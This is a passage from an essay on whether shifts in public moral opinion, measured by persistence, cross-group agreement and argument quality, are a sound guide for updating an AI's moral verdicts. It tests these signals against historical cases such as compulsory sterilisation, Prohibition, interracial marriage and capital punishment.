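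Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023. By 2026 it was 62 percent, as Fortune (2026) reports. Had the earlier rise continued, it should have reached 76 percent by then, and the 14-point gap is far beyond sampling error. The share who find abortion morally acceptable also fell, from 54 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), though that drop is close to what chance could produce.

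Defenders of the theory can reply that it was never meant to predict swings. Under the theory, events have a temporary effect and arguments a constant one, so acceptance should start rising again. If acceptance is still near 62 percent in 2030, the theory will have failed on the issue where it predicts the strongest push, because the model cannot produce a lasting reversal while the arguments stay the same. Comparisons within the General Social Survey will be less clear-cut, since its *What's New in 2024* explains that the survey has kept changing how it collects answers.

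### Is it really the arguments?

The theory could predict trends correctly for the wrong reason. If growing wealth drives moral change, as Hanson argues, the opinions with an argument advantage could spread even if nobody persuaded anybody.

Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the persuasion step directly in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. They asked 375 Americans for their positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage, then had them read short arguments based on either individualizing concerns (care and fairness) or binding concerns (loyalty, authority and tradition). Individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives, while binding arguments moved only conservatives. Participants' moral values mattered more than their party. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public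 debate*, Strimling describes the result as a moral tilt in public debate. The experiment is good evidence for the theory's fourth assumption, though an effect measured straight after reading a short text may not last.

Eriksson and colleagues looked for evidence of persuasion in everyday life. They found that liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions than liberals who rarely did, while discussion made little difference among conservatives. The model predicts both results, because discussion exposes liberals to arguments that mostly push them toward liberal opinions. But liberals who often discuss politics may also just know better which opinions other liberals expect of them.

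The larger problem is that the theory describes adults changing their minds, while most of the trend comes from cohort replacement, in which younger generations replace older ones. In *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, Downey combined 53 questions from the General Social Survey into one measure and found that the average share of conservative answers fell by 16.4 percentage points between 1972 and 2024. About 11.8 of those points came from cohort replacement and only 4.6 from people changing their minds, so persuading adults can account for less than a third of the trend. The theory might still explain the rest if arguments mostly influence teenagers, who haven't settled on a view yet. That is plausible, but the model describes a different process, and Jansson and Strimling's experiment can't confirm it because the participants were adults.

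### Arguments that survive discussion

Most people answer a survey question in a few seconds. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, invented the deliberative poll to find out what they would think with more time and information. Researchers survey a random sample and invite its members to a meeting that usually lasts a weekend. Participants get briefing material that advocates on several sides have checked, discuss it in small groups with a neutral moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other. They then answer the survey again.

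At the first such poll, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent, while support for the death penalty hardly changed. Discussion seems to have affected beliefs about whether prison works more than beliefs about what murderers deserve.

A larger American event in 2019, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. A control group answered the same surveys without attending. Republican support for making unauthorised immigrants go home before they could apply to return fell from 79 to 40 percent, and Democrats became less supportive of some of the more expensive left-wing proposals. The parties generally moved closer together. When Fishkin and his colleagues followed up about a year later, they found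 lasting differences in political engagement and in how participants voted. Those findings don't establish that each new opinion lasted, and after a weekend of balanced discussion people return to their usual news and friends.

Ireland used a similar method on a moral question. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens chosen to resemble the adult population spent five weekends considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Of those citizens who voted, 64 percent favoured allowing abortion for any reason, usually with a time limit. In the 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the ban. The citizens' considered view was a good guide to the referendum result, but without a control group we can't tell how much the discussion shaped that view.

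The effect of discussion depends heavily on who takes part. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss same-sex civil unions and other subjects only with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. An opinion may therefore be less reliable after discussion among like-minded people than it was before.

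A developer could use a deliberative poll to test a shift before acting on it. For the stranger's video, 300 randomly chosen adults might hear from people who post such videos, people who have appeared in them, and a lawyer. If disapproval then rose from 44 percent to 65, the earlier fall from 70 would look like a change people hadn't thought through. If it stayed at 44, the new opinion would have passed a fairly demanding test. Recruiting enough people is expensive, and whoever chooses the speakers and writes the briefing has a lot of influence over the result, which will matter to anyone who suspects the developer of bias.

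### Conversations on the doorstep

Deep canvassing is a way of changing minds with a single long conversation. A canvasser asks a voter for their opinion without judging it, tells a personal story, and invites the voter to recall a time when someone treated them badly for being different. The voter then considers whether that experience bears on the issue.

A celebrated 2014 study of the method reported that gay canvassers had lasting effects on support for same-sex marriage, but its data proved unreliable and *Science* retracted it. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped to expose the problem, then ran an experiment in Miami. Canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about either transgender people or, for the control group, recycling. The 501 voters answered follow-up surveys for three months. Those who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer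 towards them on a 100-point scale than the control group did, and the difference remained at the end. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them the opposing side's arguments.

Three later experiments, which Kalla and Broockman published in 2020, produced smaller effects. Canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The effects were between 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations, or about 2 to 4 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. In the immigration experiment, the effect lasted at least four months.

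In another version of that experiment, canvassers gave arguments but didn't exchange stories, and this had no detectable effect. That is a difficulty for moral argument theory, which requires that arguments change people's minds at least occasionally. Its defenders can reply that an effect too small to detect in one conversation could still add up over thousands of them, and that a story about being mistreated may work by making an argument about harm easier to grasp.

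Lasting effects don't make the new opinion right. Campaigners chose the stories, and nobody sent canvassers to the same doors with stories from the other side. A person who lost a job to foreign competition, or who regrets a medical transition, might also change listeners' minds for months. The reason to count these conversations as evidence is that voters may learn something true about other people's lives. A study would therefore be more informative if it tested which opinions hold up when voters hear moving stories from both sides.

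### Signs that an argument is sound

Researchers can measure persuasion and run deliberative polls, but no survey can measure whether a moral argument is sound. Philosophers have suggested some indirect signs of soundness.

In a 2010 newspaper essay, Kwame Anthony Appiah asked which present practices future generations will condemn, and drew three signs from the history of slavery:

- People have already heard the arguments against the practice, often for a long time.
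- Its defenders tend not to offer moral arguments and appeal instead to tradition, human nature or necessity, as when planters asked how anyone could grow cotton without slaves.
- Its supporters avoid learning facts that would trouble them, as people did who wore the cotton without thinking about who had picked it.

Appiah thought four practices of his own time showed these signs: the American prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and the destruction of the environment.

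The first sign is weak on its own. Ancient Greek writers argued against eating meat, and more than two thousand years later most people still eat it. The other two are better evidence of the quality of the arguments, because supporters of a practice that was easy to defend would have little reason to change the subject or look away. For the stranger's video, a developer could check whether people who post such videos can explain why the stranger's wishes don't matter, and whether they ever find out what happened to the stranger afterwards.

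On a divisive issue, though, each side can find the signs in the other. Opponents of abortion say its defenders appeal to necessity and avoid looking at what the procedure does to the fetus. Supporters of abortion rights say opponents appeal to tradition and avoid looking at what a ban does to women. Appiah's second sign also depends on the assumption that tradition isn't a moral reason, and many conservatives would say it is.

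In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a more ordinary kind of reasoning, in which people notice that they have treated similar cases differently. Suppose someone thinks it wrong to publish a stranger's medical record but fine to post a video of a stranger having a seizure. A friend asks what the difference is. The person might answer that the seizure happened in public. The friend can test that answer by asking whether it would be fine to publish a medical letter that the stranger had dropped in the street. If no answer holds up, the person has to give up one of the two judgments or keep looking for a difference.

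On this account, opinion improves when many people remove such inconsistencies, which they can do without agreeing on a general theory of ethics. Each person starts from judgments they already hold, so nobody has to accept an outsider's values first. A change that comes about this way has more in its favour than popularity.

Some evidence suggests that moral reasoning in a classroom can change behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The students also had the chance to watch a video, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the argument, the video or the discussion caused the drop.

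Consistency doesn't settle which of two conflicting judgments to give up. Singer argued in 1972 that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give money to save distant strangers. A reader who sees no difference between the cases could become more generous or decide that nobody has a duty to save the child. Nearly everyone finds the second conclusion absurd, but that reaction is itself a moral judgment. Even professional philosophers can judge cases differently depending on which one they read first, as Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found with some well-known dilemmas.

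Developers can apply this method to an AI without waiting for the public, by writing pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as the religion or politics of the people involved, and looking for verdicts that change when they shouldn't. An inconsistency shows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, or that the system is relying on a difference nobody has stated. Developers need further argument to decide which.

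### From "it spreads" to "it is sound"

Argument advantage is easy to measure, so it would be convenient if the arguments that spread were also the sound ones. One could argue that nearly everyone accepts harm, fairness and liberty as reasons, so a view with more of these reasons behind it is better justified, and its spread is therefore a sign of progress.

One objection is that the outcome can depend on which kinds of argument the measure counts. Suppose people tick liberty as a reason to let protesters burn the national flag, and loyalty, authority and purity as reasons to forbid it. Permission has an advantage of 0.25 when only the four widely accepted kinds of argument count, but it would have a disadvantage of 2/7, or about 0.29, if all seven counted equally. Every tick also has the same weight, so a weak argument about harm counts as much as a strong one, and restricting what someone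 may post counts as much as driving someone to despair.

The wording of the arguments matters too. Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard* quotes the founders of moral foundations theory, who say their idea of fairness originally included equality, which liberals value more. They say that since 2011 they have instead stressed proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. The fairness arguments in Vartanova and colleagues' list are that some people are treated differently from others, that someone acts unfairly and that someone is denied their rights. None covers getting something one hasn't earned, so the list may underrate what critics of welfare mean by fairness. Vartanova and colleagues acknowledge that offering people ready-made arguments may give them ideas they didn't already have.

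The researchers can reply that conservatives fill in the form in almost the same way as liberals, so the scores don't just record what liberals think. That is a good answer to the charge that participants are biased, but it doesn't address the complaint about which columns of the form the researchers add up. They don't need to answer that complaint for forecasting, because they count the kinds of argument that persuade most people, and the test is whether the forecasts come true. The choice of columns becomes a moral one only when someone treats the score as a measure of justification.

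Another objection is that people often choose a position first and look for arguments afterwards. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, with 3,431 American participants, on abortion and on whether sex work should be legal. People on both sides said that preventing harm was very important to their view, but their general concern about harm didn't predict which side they were on. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition. Opponents of legal sex work rated harm as highly important when they read that legal sex work increases it, but played harm down and stressed other reasons when they read that legal sex work reduces it.

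If people form opinions first and find arguments for them later, an opinion may attract arguments about harm because it is already gaining ground. Its argument advantage would then be a result of the trend as well as a cause. Moral argument theory could still be right, because it requires arguments to persuade listeners, whether or not the speakers are sincere. In the same studies, both Republicans and Democrats expected arguments about harm to work best on their opponents. An insincere argument can also be sound. For example, a speaker's motives don't affect whether legal sex work is safer. It therefore makes sense to check the factual claims behind a shift separately and give little weight to how many people repeat them.

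The deepest objection comes from defenders of loyalty, authority and purity, who can say that the theory measures how far liberals ignore certain reasons, and that ignoring a reason doesn't refute it. Jonathan Haidt, one of the founders of moral foundations theory, has compared moral concerns to taste buds and argued that conservatives use more of them. Many people, including liberals, feel that something is wrong when a son never visits his dying father or a medical student jokes about a corpse, even if nobody suffers. In the 2025 study, the correlation between the speed of change and an advantage in binding arguments was −0.65, so opinion has been moving away from the side those arguments support. Someone who thinks these arguments are good will see this shift as decades of decline.

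One reply is that rules for everyone should rest on reasons everyone can accept. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of this idea for basic political questions. It is a strong consideration for a law, and perhaps for a content filter that removes people's posts. It is weaker for a chatbot's verdict that neglecting a parent is wrong, since the user is free to disagree. The idea also concerns what people may impose on one another, so the reasons Rawls would set aside could be true even if he was right.

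Another reply is that appeals to purity and authority have a bad record, since people used them to defend segregation and bans on interracial marriage. But arguments about harm have a mixed record too. Supporters of eugenics claimed to be preventing suffering, and they persuaded many educated people. They were discredited partly because their claims about heredity were false and partly because they ignored the rights of the people they sterilised. Exposing these flaws took a check of the facts and an argument about fairness, and counting ticks on a form wouldn't have supplied either.

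A more conciliatory reply is to ask what binding reasons protect. Loyalty may ensure that people can rely on one another, and respect for a corpse may comfort families and keep doctors from becoming callous. Where a binding reason can be explained this way, it can count even for people who don't care about loyalty or purity as such. Some defenders of binding reasons will say that this explanation misses the point, because they would owe respect even to a body that no family claimed.

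## How the signals would have judged past reforms

Applying persistence, agreement and quality of argument to reforms whose outcomes we know is a harder test than judging them in the abstract. Each case below imagines an AI at a date when its developers might have changed a moral verdict, and uses only evidence that people had by then. Persistence favours the change if the new view had held for about a decade, agreement if groups that usually disagreed shared it, and quality of argument if its arguments stood up to objections that informed people were already making. Scientific opinion polls began only in the 1930s, so the first two cases rely on laws, votes and published arguments.

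### Compulsory sterilisation in 1927

Eugenicists wanted to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and 15 states had passed one by 1922. Virginia's law of March 1924 let the heads of state institutions sterilise inmates whose "insanity" or "imbecility" they considered hereditary. Officials chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old inmate, as the test case, and in May 1927 the Supreme Court ruled against her eight to one. The AI has to decide whether to start accepting such operations.

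Persistence would have counted in favour of the change, because legislators kept writing new laws after state courts struck down several of them. Indiana, whose law was struck down in 1921, passed another in 1927.

Eugenics also had agreement across political lines. It had supporters in both parties, and the majority in Buck's case included William Howard Taft, a former Republican president, and Louis Brandeis, a leading progressive. Scientists from many countries had attended eugenics congresses in London and New York. No other country had a national sterilisation law yet, but Denmark, Germany, Norway and Sweden all passed one between 1929 and 1934, so a developer who waited for more agreement would soon have found it.

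The clearest holdouts were Catholics. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, was Catholic, but he wrote no opinion. Berns (1953) remarks that nobody knows whether Butler objected to the principle or to some detail.

The official argument is in the opinion by Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*. In outline, it runs:

1. The state can ask its best citizens to die for the public welfare.
2. It can therefore ask smaller sacrifices of people who weaken it.
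3. It can already compel vaccination to prevent harm, and sterilisation also prevents harm.
4. Mental deficiency is hereditary, and Carrie Buck's children would probably inherit it.
5. Therefore, the state may sterilise her.

The argument depends on the fourth premise, which Holmes didn't check. He held that the Supreme Court couldn't say the legislature and the lower court had the facts wrong. But the evidence in the trial record was thin. It included a social worker's remark that Buck's daughter, then about eight months old, looked "not quite normal".

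Anyone who read the genetics journals could also have found a problem with the larger plan. In 1917, the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett assumed, for the sake of argument, that "feeble-mindedness" came from one recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit it from both parents. If the gene makes up a share *q* of all copies, *q*² of the population has the condition. If none of those people have children, the share after *n* generations is

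*q*ₙ = *q*/(1 + *nq*)

Reducing the condition's frequency from 1 person in 100 (*q* = 0.1) to 1 in 100,000 (*q* ≈ 0.003) takes about 306 generations, or more than 8,000 years, because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a eugenicist, replied in 1924 that the drop in the first generation alone, which would be about 17 percent on these assumptions, would be worthwhile. The calculation undermined the promise of quickly ridding society of the condition, but it didn't refute eugenics.

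Others objected on grounds of liberty and fairness. The lawyer Clarence Darrow warned in 1926 that people in power would direct human breeding in their own interest. Buck's side complained that the law applied only to people in institutions, and Holmes dismissed this as the "usual last resort of constitutional arguments". The vaccination precedent was weak too, since the man in that case faced only a five-dollar fine.

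The practice then spread. According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, 31 states eventually had programmes, and they sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. An AI that accepted sterilisation in 1927 would have agreed with the law in much of the country for decades, and almost everyone now thinks it would have been wrong. Only the quality of argument signal could have prevented the mistake, and only if the developer checked the claims about heredity. A developer who asked whether most educated people found those claims convincing would have made the same mistake as Holmes.

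### Prohibition in 1919

The US Constitution sets a stricter test for change than most AI developers would. An amendment proposed by Congress needs two-thirds of each house and then three-quarters of the states. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink, passed easily. Congress sent it to the states in December 1917, the 36th of the 48 states ratified it on 16 January 1919, and 45 had done so by the end of February. Only Connecticut and Rhode Island never ratified it. In the House, about 69 percent of both the Democrats and the Republicans who voted supported it.

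Support for prohibition was also long-standing. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union was founded in 1874 and the Anti-Saloon League in 1893, and Kansas had banned alcohol since the early 1880s. An AI that had come to treat selling alcohol as wrong would have had unusually good evidence of both persistence and agreement.

There were reasons for doubt even then. Maine had banned alcohol in 1851, about a dozen states had copied it within a few years, and most of those laws soon disappeared. The amendment also went through during and just after a war, when hostility towards German-American brewers and the need to save grain helped the dry side. A developer might have suspected that part of the support would fade with the war.

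Agreement among legislatures was also broader than agreement among voters. Ohio's legislature ratified the amendment, but in November 1919 the state's voters rejected its decision by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million. Supporters didn't all have the same ban in mind, either. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and some people expected beer and light wine to stay legal, but in October 1919 Congress set the limit at half a percent alcohol.

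The arguments were mixed. Drink led to violence and poverty, so prohibitionists had a strong argument from harm, while their opponents could appeal to liberty. The prohibitionists' case was weakest in its prediction that a ban would work. Taft warned before ratification that the trade would pass from law-abiding businesses to criminals. Nobody in 1919 could show that he was right about the whole country, but a careful developer would have treated the question as open.

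Taft turned out to be largely right, and the states repealed the amendment in December 1933. Economists have estimated that drinking fell steeply at first under the ban, then climbed back to perhaps 60 or 70 percent of its earlier level. Some opponents of alcohol therefore think the country gave up on a partial success. Mississippi stayed dry until 1966. Repeal shows that Americans rejected the ban, but not that they had come to see heavy drinking as harmless. A developer would therefore have had to reverse a verdict on selling alcohol without necessarily changing one on drunkenness.

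### Interracial marriage in 1967

On 20 March 1924, Virginia approved both its sterilisation law and a stricter ban on marriage between white people and people of other races. Richard Loving, who was white, and Mildred Jeter, who was not, married in Washington, D.C., in 1958 and went home to Virginia. A judge there sentenced them to a year in prison, suspended on condition that they leave the state for 25 years. In June 1967, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban in *Loving v. Virginia*.

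The signals conflicted on whether an AI that condemned such marriages should have changed its verdict that month. In 1958, when Gallup first asked about marriages between Black and white people, 4 percent of Americans approved, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*. Approval was too low for most groups to have agreed on a new view. State law gave more evidence of persistence. Fourteen states had repealed their bans in the previous 15 years, leaving 16 with bans, so the trend among legislatures was steady even though the public apparently disliked what they were allowing.

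The arguments for Virginia's ban on interracial marriage were poor by standards its own defenders accepted. The trial judge wrote that God had put the races on separate continents and hadn't meant them to mix. The state's lawyers argued that the law treated the races equally because it punished both spouses, and that judges should leave any scientific dispute to the legislature. Chief Justice Earl Warren pointed out that Virginia banned only marriages that involved a white person. A law meant to protect the "integrity" of every race would also have stopped a Black person from marrying an Asian person.

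Opinion took a long time to follow. According to Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*, disapproval was more common than approval until 1983, and approval didn't pass 50 percent until 1997. It reached 86 percent in 2011 and 94 percent in 2021. The gap in approval between Black and white Americans averaged 32 points from 1968 to 1994 and 13 points from 1997 to 2011, according to Gallup figures quoted by the radio station WTLC. By 2021, approval hardly differed between groups. Axios' *The rise of interracial marriage* (2022) reports approval of 91 percent among people aged 50 and over and 93 percent in the South, where most of the last bans had been in force.

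A developer who waited for a national majority would have kept the old verdict for 30 years after *Loving*, and one who required a majority of white Americans might have kept it longer. This is the clearest missed update of the four. A rule that let a good argument override nine people in ten would have avoided it, but that rule is dangerous because eugenicists also thought they had a good argument that the public was slow to accept.

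### Capital punishment in 1972

The last case has more data. Gallup (2006) lists its polls on whether Americans favour the death penalty for a person convicted of murder:

| | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1953 | 68 | 25 |
| May 1966 | 42 | 47 |
| June 1967 | 54 | 38 |
| January 1969 | 51 | 40 |
| March 1972 | 50 | 41 |
| November 1972 | 57 | 32 |
| April 1976 | 66 | 26 |
| September 1994 | 80 | 16 |
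| May 2006 | 65 | 28 |

In June 1972, the Supreme Court struck down nearly all existing death penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia*. Suppose the developers had to decide that month whether the AI should begin to condemn executing murderers.

The decline in executions impressed opponents of the death penalty more than any other evidence. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Brennan, one of the five justices in the majority, cited an average of 167 executions a year in the 1930s, 128 in the 1940s and 72 in the 1950s, and none since June 1967. He concluded that society had "almost totally rejected" the punishment.

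His own figures allow another interpretation. Courts imposed an average of 106 death sentences a year from 1961 to 1970, including 127 in 1970, and the number of people on death row rose from 219 to 608 over the decade. Juries were still choosing death, but judges and governors were stopping or delaying many of the executions. A decline in executions that happens this way is weaker evidence of what the public thinks.

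The polls didn't show that the public had rejected the death penalty either. Support had fallen by 26 points between 1953 and 1966, but rebounded by 12 within about a year and then stayed close to 50 percent. There was also no agreement on abolition. Forty states still had death penalty laws, and voters in Colorado in 1966 and Illinois in 1970 had chosen to keep theirs, although Oregon voters had abolished theirs in 1964.

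Thurgood Marshall, another justice in the majority, relied on quality of argument. He thought most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they learned how it worked. This resembles the idea behind a deliberative poll, except that Marshall had to predict the result. A developer in 1972 could have treated his prediction only as a reasonable guess.

Read carefully, all three signals would therefore have given the developers reason to wait. Many well-informed people read them differently. Potter Stewart, who also voted with the majority, told his clerks that the death penalty in the United States "was finished", according to The Marshall Project's *It's Been 40 Years Since the Supreme Court Tried to Fix the Death Penalty* (2016). *The Death Penalty Returns*, a textbook chapter, allows that it may have been reasonable at the time to expect the decline to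 continue.

Within four years, at least 35 states had passed new death penalty laws. California's voters had amended their constitution to overrule the state supreme court on the subject, and more than 460 people were under sentence of death. Justice Stewart cited all of this in *Gregg v. Georgia* in 1976, when the U.S. Supreme Court let executions resume under the new laws.

Support for the death penalty rose 7 points between March and November 1972 and kept growing for two decades, so the change was lasting. The rise looks like a backlash against *Furman*, but the ruling can't be the whole cause, because support had been recovering since 1966 and the murder rate roughly doubled between 1963 and 1974.

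In *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall conceded that the new laws were significant but stood by his prediction, citing a recent study in which informed people's opinions differed from those of the uninformed. But changes of opinion that come from learning more may not last. The criminologist Robert Bohm later found that students who had taken a course on the death penalty mostly drifted back towards their original views within two or three years.

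Facts about deterrence have had surprisingly little effect on support for the death penalty. In 1985, 62 percent of Americans told Gallup that it lowered the murder rate, and 72 percent supported it. By 2006, belief in deterrence had fallen by 28 points and support by only 7. Many supporters say murderers deserve to die, and a study of murder rates can't prove or disprove that. Marshall may have overestimated how much of the disagreement came from ignorance.

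### How judges counted the states

American courts have had to build a working rule from signals like these, because the Eighth Amendment bans "cruel and unusual punishments" and the Supreme Court doesn't give those words a fixed meaning. Teaching American History's *Gregg v. Georgia* traces this approach to a 1910 case. In 1958, Chief Justice Warren wrote that judges should interpret the amendment by society's "evolving standards of decency", which he linked to the progress of a maturing society. This assumes that a society's standards improve as they change.

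The Court first looks for evidence of current values, mainly in state laws and jury sentences, and then asks whether it has its own reasons to disagree. Judges have been wary of opinion polls because the results vary with the pollster and the wording, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*. Stewart gave a reason for caution about this approach. Voters can correct a legislature's mistake at the next election, but they need a constitutional amendment if the Court wrongly bans a punishment.

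The case that relied most openly on a trend was *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. In 1989, the Court had refused to do so because only two states with the death penalty exempted them. By 2002, 18 of 38 did, and no state had dropped its exemption. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the number mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". He added that laws protecting violent offenders are hard to pass, so legislators were voting against their usual interests, which makes their agreement better evidence.

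Antonin Scalia's dissent disputed nearly every step of the majority's argument. He objected that 18 of the 38 states with the death penalty, or 47 percent, didn't amount to a consensus. Adding the 12 states without any death penalty gives 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, so the result depends on whether those states count. Eleven of the 18 laws protected only people convicted, or whose crimes took place, after the law came in, which suggested to Scalia that legislators didn't find the older practice intolerable. He also gave little weight to the direction of change, because every state with the death penalty had started out allowing these executions, so a state's first change could only be to restrict them.

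The real evidence was therefore that no state had repealed its law, and it was weaker than it sounds. By Scalia's count, the laws had been in force for an average of 6.8 years, or about 122 years in total across 18 states. If each law had a 2.5 percent chance of repeal every year, the chance of seeing no repeals in that time would be 0.975¹²², or about 5 percent. Yet at that rate, around 40 percent of the laws would be gone in 20 years. The record in 2002 could barely rule out a trend that fragile, even if the states had acted independently, and they had probably copied one another.

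Stevens partly answered this in a footnote. Over the same 13 years, only two states had raised the minimum age for execution, although change on that question could also go only one way at first. So the speed of a trend is informative even when its direction isn't. But in 2005 the Court also banned the execution of offenders under 18, after just five states had changed their position. Critics could fairly conclude that the justices' own moral views strongly influenced the ruling.

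Scalia quoted an earlier warning by Sandra Day O'Connor, based on *Furman*. She wrote that in 1972, people might have inferred from the figures that Americans had rejected the death penalty. If the Court had then banned it outright, legislatures would probably never have been able to show that the inference was wrong. Scalia wrote that the Eighth Amendment "is not a ratchet" that turns a temporary consensus on leniency into a permanent rule.

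Trends towards harsher punishment test that charge. Between 1995 and 2007, six states made the rape of a child punishable by death. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court decided by five votes to four that six states were too few, and banned the penalty for that crime. Florida passed a law in 2023 that allows the penalty and declares that *Kennedy* was wrong. Tennessee followed in 2024, and Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma in 2025. That is at least five states in three years, all moving the same way, compared with 16 in 13 years before *Atkins*. Judges who count only trends towards leniency would be using the ratchet that Scalia described.

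Defenders of *Kennedy* can reply that legislators can vote for these laws as a protest without having to answer for an execution, since states can't carry out such a sentence while the ruling stands. They can also say that most states still have no such law. Both replies are reasonable, but the first also shows how a ruling distorts the evidence that judges would need to reconsider it.

### The death penalty in 2026

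More than half a century after *Furman*, a developer would still struggle to say what Americans think about the death penalty. The figures in the table come from the Death Penalty Information Center's summary of Gallup's two 2026 polls and from the Pew Research Center report *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026).

| | Gallup (%) | Pew, July (%) |
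|---|---|---|
| Favour it for convicted murderers | 49 (October) | 66 |
| Oppose it | 45 (October) | 32 |
| Consider it morally acceptable or justified | 52 (published in June) | 68 |
| Consider it morally unacceptable or wrong | 39 (published in June) | 28 |

Gallup's 49 percent is its first result below half since 1971, while Pew's 66 percent is 6 points higher than in 2021. Much of the gap comes from how the two organisations ask. Gallup interviews people by telephone, while most of Pew's panel answers online. When Pew ran telephone and online surveys at nearly the same times in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they favour executions. Pew's moral question also includes the phrase "a crime like murder", which may make people think of a killer.

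The timing differed too. Gallup's October interviews began the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike. Angelus News' *Poll: Support for death penalty dips to minority among US adults* (2026) reports that, during the interviews, President Trump cancelled a plan by the defence secretary to broadcast an execution live. Some of the latest drop could be a reaction to that news. The drop from Gallup's 2025 result is also only 3 points, well within sampling error.

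The longer decline in Gallup's polls is real, but it differs by party. *Facts About the Death Penalty* (Anderson, 2025) reports that between 2000 and 2025, support fell from 56 to 32 percent among Democrats and by 21 points among independents, while it stayed at about 80 percent among Republicans. Republican support was 73 percent in October 2026, according to *Podpora trestu smrti klesla v USA na 55-ročné minimum, ukázal nový prieskum* (2026), on the Slovak news site 24hod.sk. The lower figure could be the start of a decline among Republicans too, or noise from a sample of a few hundred people.

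Support for the death penalty has also begun to differ by age. Gallup's *Drop in Death Penalty Support Led by Younger Generations* (2024) found that fewer than half of adults born after 1980 favoured it, compared with about six in ten older adults. Two decades earlier, age had made no meaningful difference. If these generations keep their views, support will fall further as younger adults replace older ones. Pew found a smaller gap, with 59 percent support among adults under 30 and 67 percent among those aged 65 and over.

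### The four results together

The table gives each signal's reading at the stated date. "Yes" means that it favoured the new verdict.

| Case and new verdict | Persistence | Agreement | Argument | What followed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation, 1927: acceptable | Yes | Mostly yes, with Catholics opposed | Yes to most experts, no to those who checked the facts | Spread to 31 states, then ended and fell into disgrace | Mistaken update if the AI changed |
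| Prohibition, 1919: selling alcohol is wrong | Yes, despite an earlier wave that failed | Yes among legislatures, less clear among voters | Mixed | Repeal in 1933 | Mistaken update if the AI changed |
| Interracial marriage, 1967: acceptable | Yes in state laws, no in polls | No | Yes | Approval rose to 94 percent by 2021 | Missed update if the AI didn't change |
| Capital punishment, 1972: wrong | Yes in executions, no in polls | No | Disputed | Support rose to 80 percent by 1994, then fell | Mistaken update if judged by the next two decades, morally disputed |

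Persistence and agreement did badly in the first two cases, where they favoured changes that most people now regard as mistakes. Agreement was also wrong in the third. Quality of argument did best, but it also benefits most from hindsight. Punnett's calculation stands out today because historians looked for people who had seen the problem. In 1927, a developer would have had to pick it out from a large literature in which most authors with scientific credentials disagreed about what followed from it.

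Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. A method that was right half the time would get all four right once in 16 attempts. These four are also famous partly because something went wrong or took a long time, so they may make the signals look worse than they are. Women's suffrage became part of the Constitution in August 1920, 19 months after Prohibition. It followed an even longer campaign than Prohibition's but had less agreement behind it, since several Southern states rejected it and Tennessee provided the last ratification needed, by a single vote. It has lasted, and hardly anyone wants to undo it. Including it would have counted in favor of persistence as a signal and, once again, against agreement.

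The entries in the "type of error" column also depend on present values. That is easy to accept for sterilisation and interracial marriage, where people of nearly all political outlooks agree. For capital punishment, an abolitionist can say that an AI that condemned it in 1972 would have been right and the public wrong, while a supporter can say that the AI would have mistaken a dip in public support for moral insight. The entries also depend on when the reviewer marks them. In 1937, when a poll for *Fortune* magazine found about two-thirds of Americans in favour of sterilising "mental defectives", a reviewer would probably have marked the 1927 update as correct.
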